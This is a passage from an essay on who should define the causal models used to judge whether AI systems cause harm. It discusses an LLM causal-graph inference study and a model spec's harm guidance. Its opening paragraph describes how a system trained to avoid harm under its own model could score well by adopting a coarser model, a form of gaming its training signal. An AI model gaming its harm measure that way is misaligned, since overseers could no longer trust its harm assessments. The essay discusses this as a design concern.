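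The objection to letting a system use its own model is that it would judge its conduct by a model that outsiders can only partly recover. Suppose developers train a system to avoid harm as measured by its own model. The system could score well by acting differently or by having a model with fewer intermediate variables, since an action that counts as harmful under a finer model may not count as harmful under a coarser one. The training signal would not distinguish between the two.

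Bellot and colleagues say people could conceivably hold AI systems morally accountable for harm, since such systems may have beliefs about it. Kacianka restricts accountability to natural and legal persons, so that someone always has to answer for the system. Kacianka's view seems safer, because if the system's internal model is wrong, somebody else needs a reason to find out.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) tested how well current AI systems build causal models, using 292 academic papers that each contain a diagram of causes and effects. They removed the diagram and explicit references to it, gave the text to a language model, and asked it to draw the causal graph. The original diagrams had 25 variables and 37 links on average. A second language model scored the answers, partly by comparing them with the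 diagram and partly by checking whether the text supported them.

The study's later revision covers ten language models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average F1 score of 0.535 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are valid with the share of the correct answers it finds. The language models rarely invented things or reversed the direction of a link. Between 85% and 90% of the links they drew had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched a link in the authors' diagram.

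Saklad and colleagues read this as a failure of causal reasoning, and some of it surely is. In one case, DeepSeek R1 read a paper on farming in China's Qinba Mountains that describes sunshine, rainfall and farmland as fundamental to agriculture. R1 left sunshine and rainfall out of its graph and linked farmland to cash crops instead of to total grain output. Only variables in a model can be causes in it, so in R1's model a drought could not have harmed a farmer whose grain failed.

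But the same numbers could also mean that one text supports many reasonable causal models, of which the authors published one. The researchers had to tell the language models how many variables to use, because otherwise the task has no definite answer. Yet even when they supplied the authors' list of variables, the best F1 score for links was only 0.551, so the disagreement isn't just about how to name variables or how finely to divide them.

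The study has limits as evidence about harm. It measures agreement with the authors and doesn't test whether a language model would draw the same graph twice. About 90% of the diagrams contain feedback loops, which the definitions of harm exclude. All ten language models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A stronger model might well find more of the authors' links, but someone would still have to say how many variables there should be.

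### Dividing the choice

No one of these candidates should fix the whole model, because its parts call for different kinds of authority. The equations are a matter of evidence, so whoever can run the experiments should settle them, and people outside the company should be able to repeat the tests. The person affected should have the main say over the utilities. A regulator can set the default and a minimum list of variables to record before anything goes wrong. Only the developer is in a position to write the first complete draft, and she should publish it. Anyone with a stake should then be able to propose a missing option or event, and the developer should have to explain why it doesn't belong.

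Under this arrangement, a court might later judge a system by a more detailed model than the one it had when it acted. We already treat people this way, though it sounds unfair. A driver who never thought of braking can still have harmed someone by not braking. Whether we blame him depends partly on whether he could reasonably have thought of it. For a system, the corresponding question is whether its developer had a good reason to leave the option out.

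Some disputes would remain, such as the one between the two models of the coin-toss drug. If the evidence isn't enough to choose between them, the honest course is to give the system both, along with a rule for acting under that uncertainty, and to publish the rule as well.

### Guidance written in words

All of this assumes there is an explicit model to divide. For the language models that most people use, developers describe harm in prose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains one such document, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The Spec's aims include preventing serious harm to users and other people. The models are meant to follow a chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, and not to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative.

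An aim such as preventing serious harm doesn't come with variables, ranges or a default. The language model has to supply the equivalent each time, in whatever form it represents them, and its choice can determine whether something counts as harm. Suppose a user asks how to open a common type of lock, and later uses the answer to burgle a flat. Without the answer, he would have learned the same method from a library book. If the causal model includes only the answer and the burglary, the answer made no difference, so it did no harm. If we add a variable for whether he learned the method from the book, the answer harmed the flat's owner, just as the pickpocket harmed the tourist once the causal model included his accomplice.

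People who write guidance for AI systems could say in a sentence whether help that a user could easily have found elsewhere counts as harm. They could also say whether to compare an answer with refusing, answering in part, or asking why the user wants to know. This would specify less than a causal model does, but outsiders could read it and object to it, which they can't do with variables that a language model chooses.
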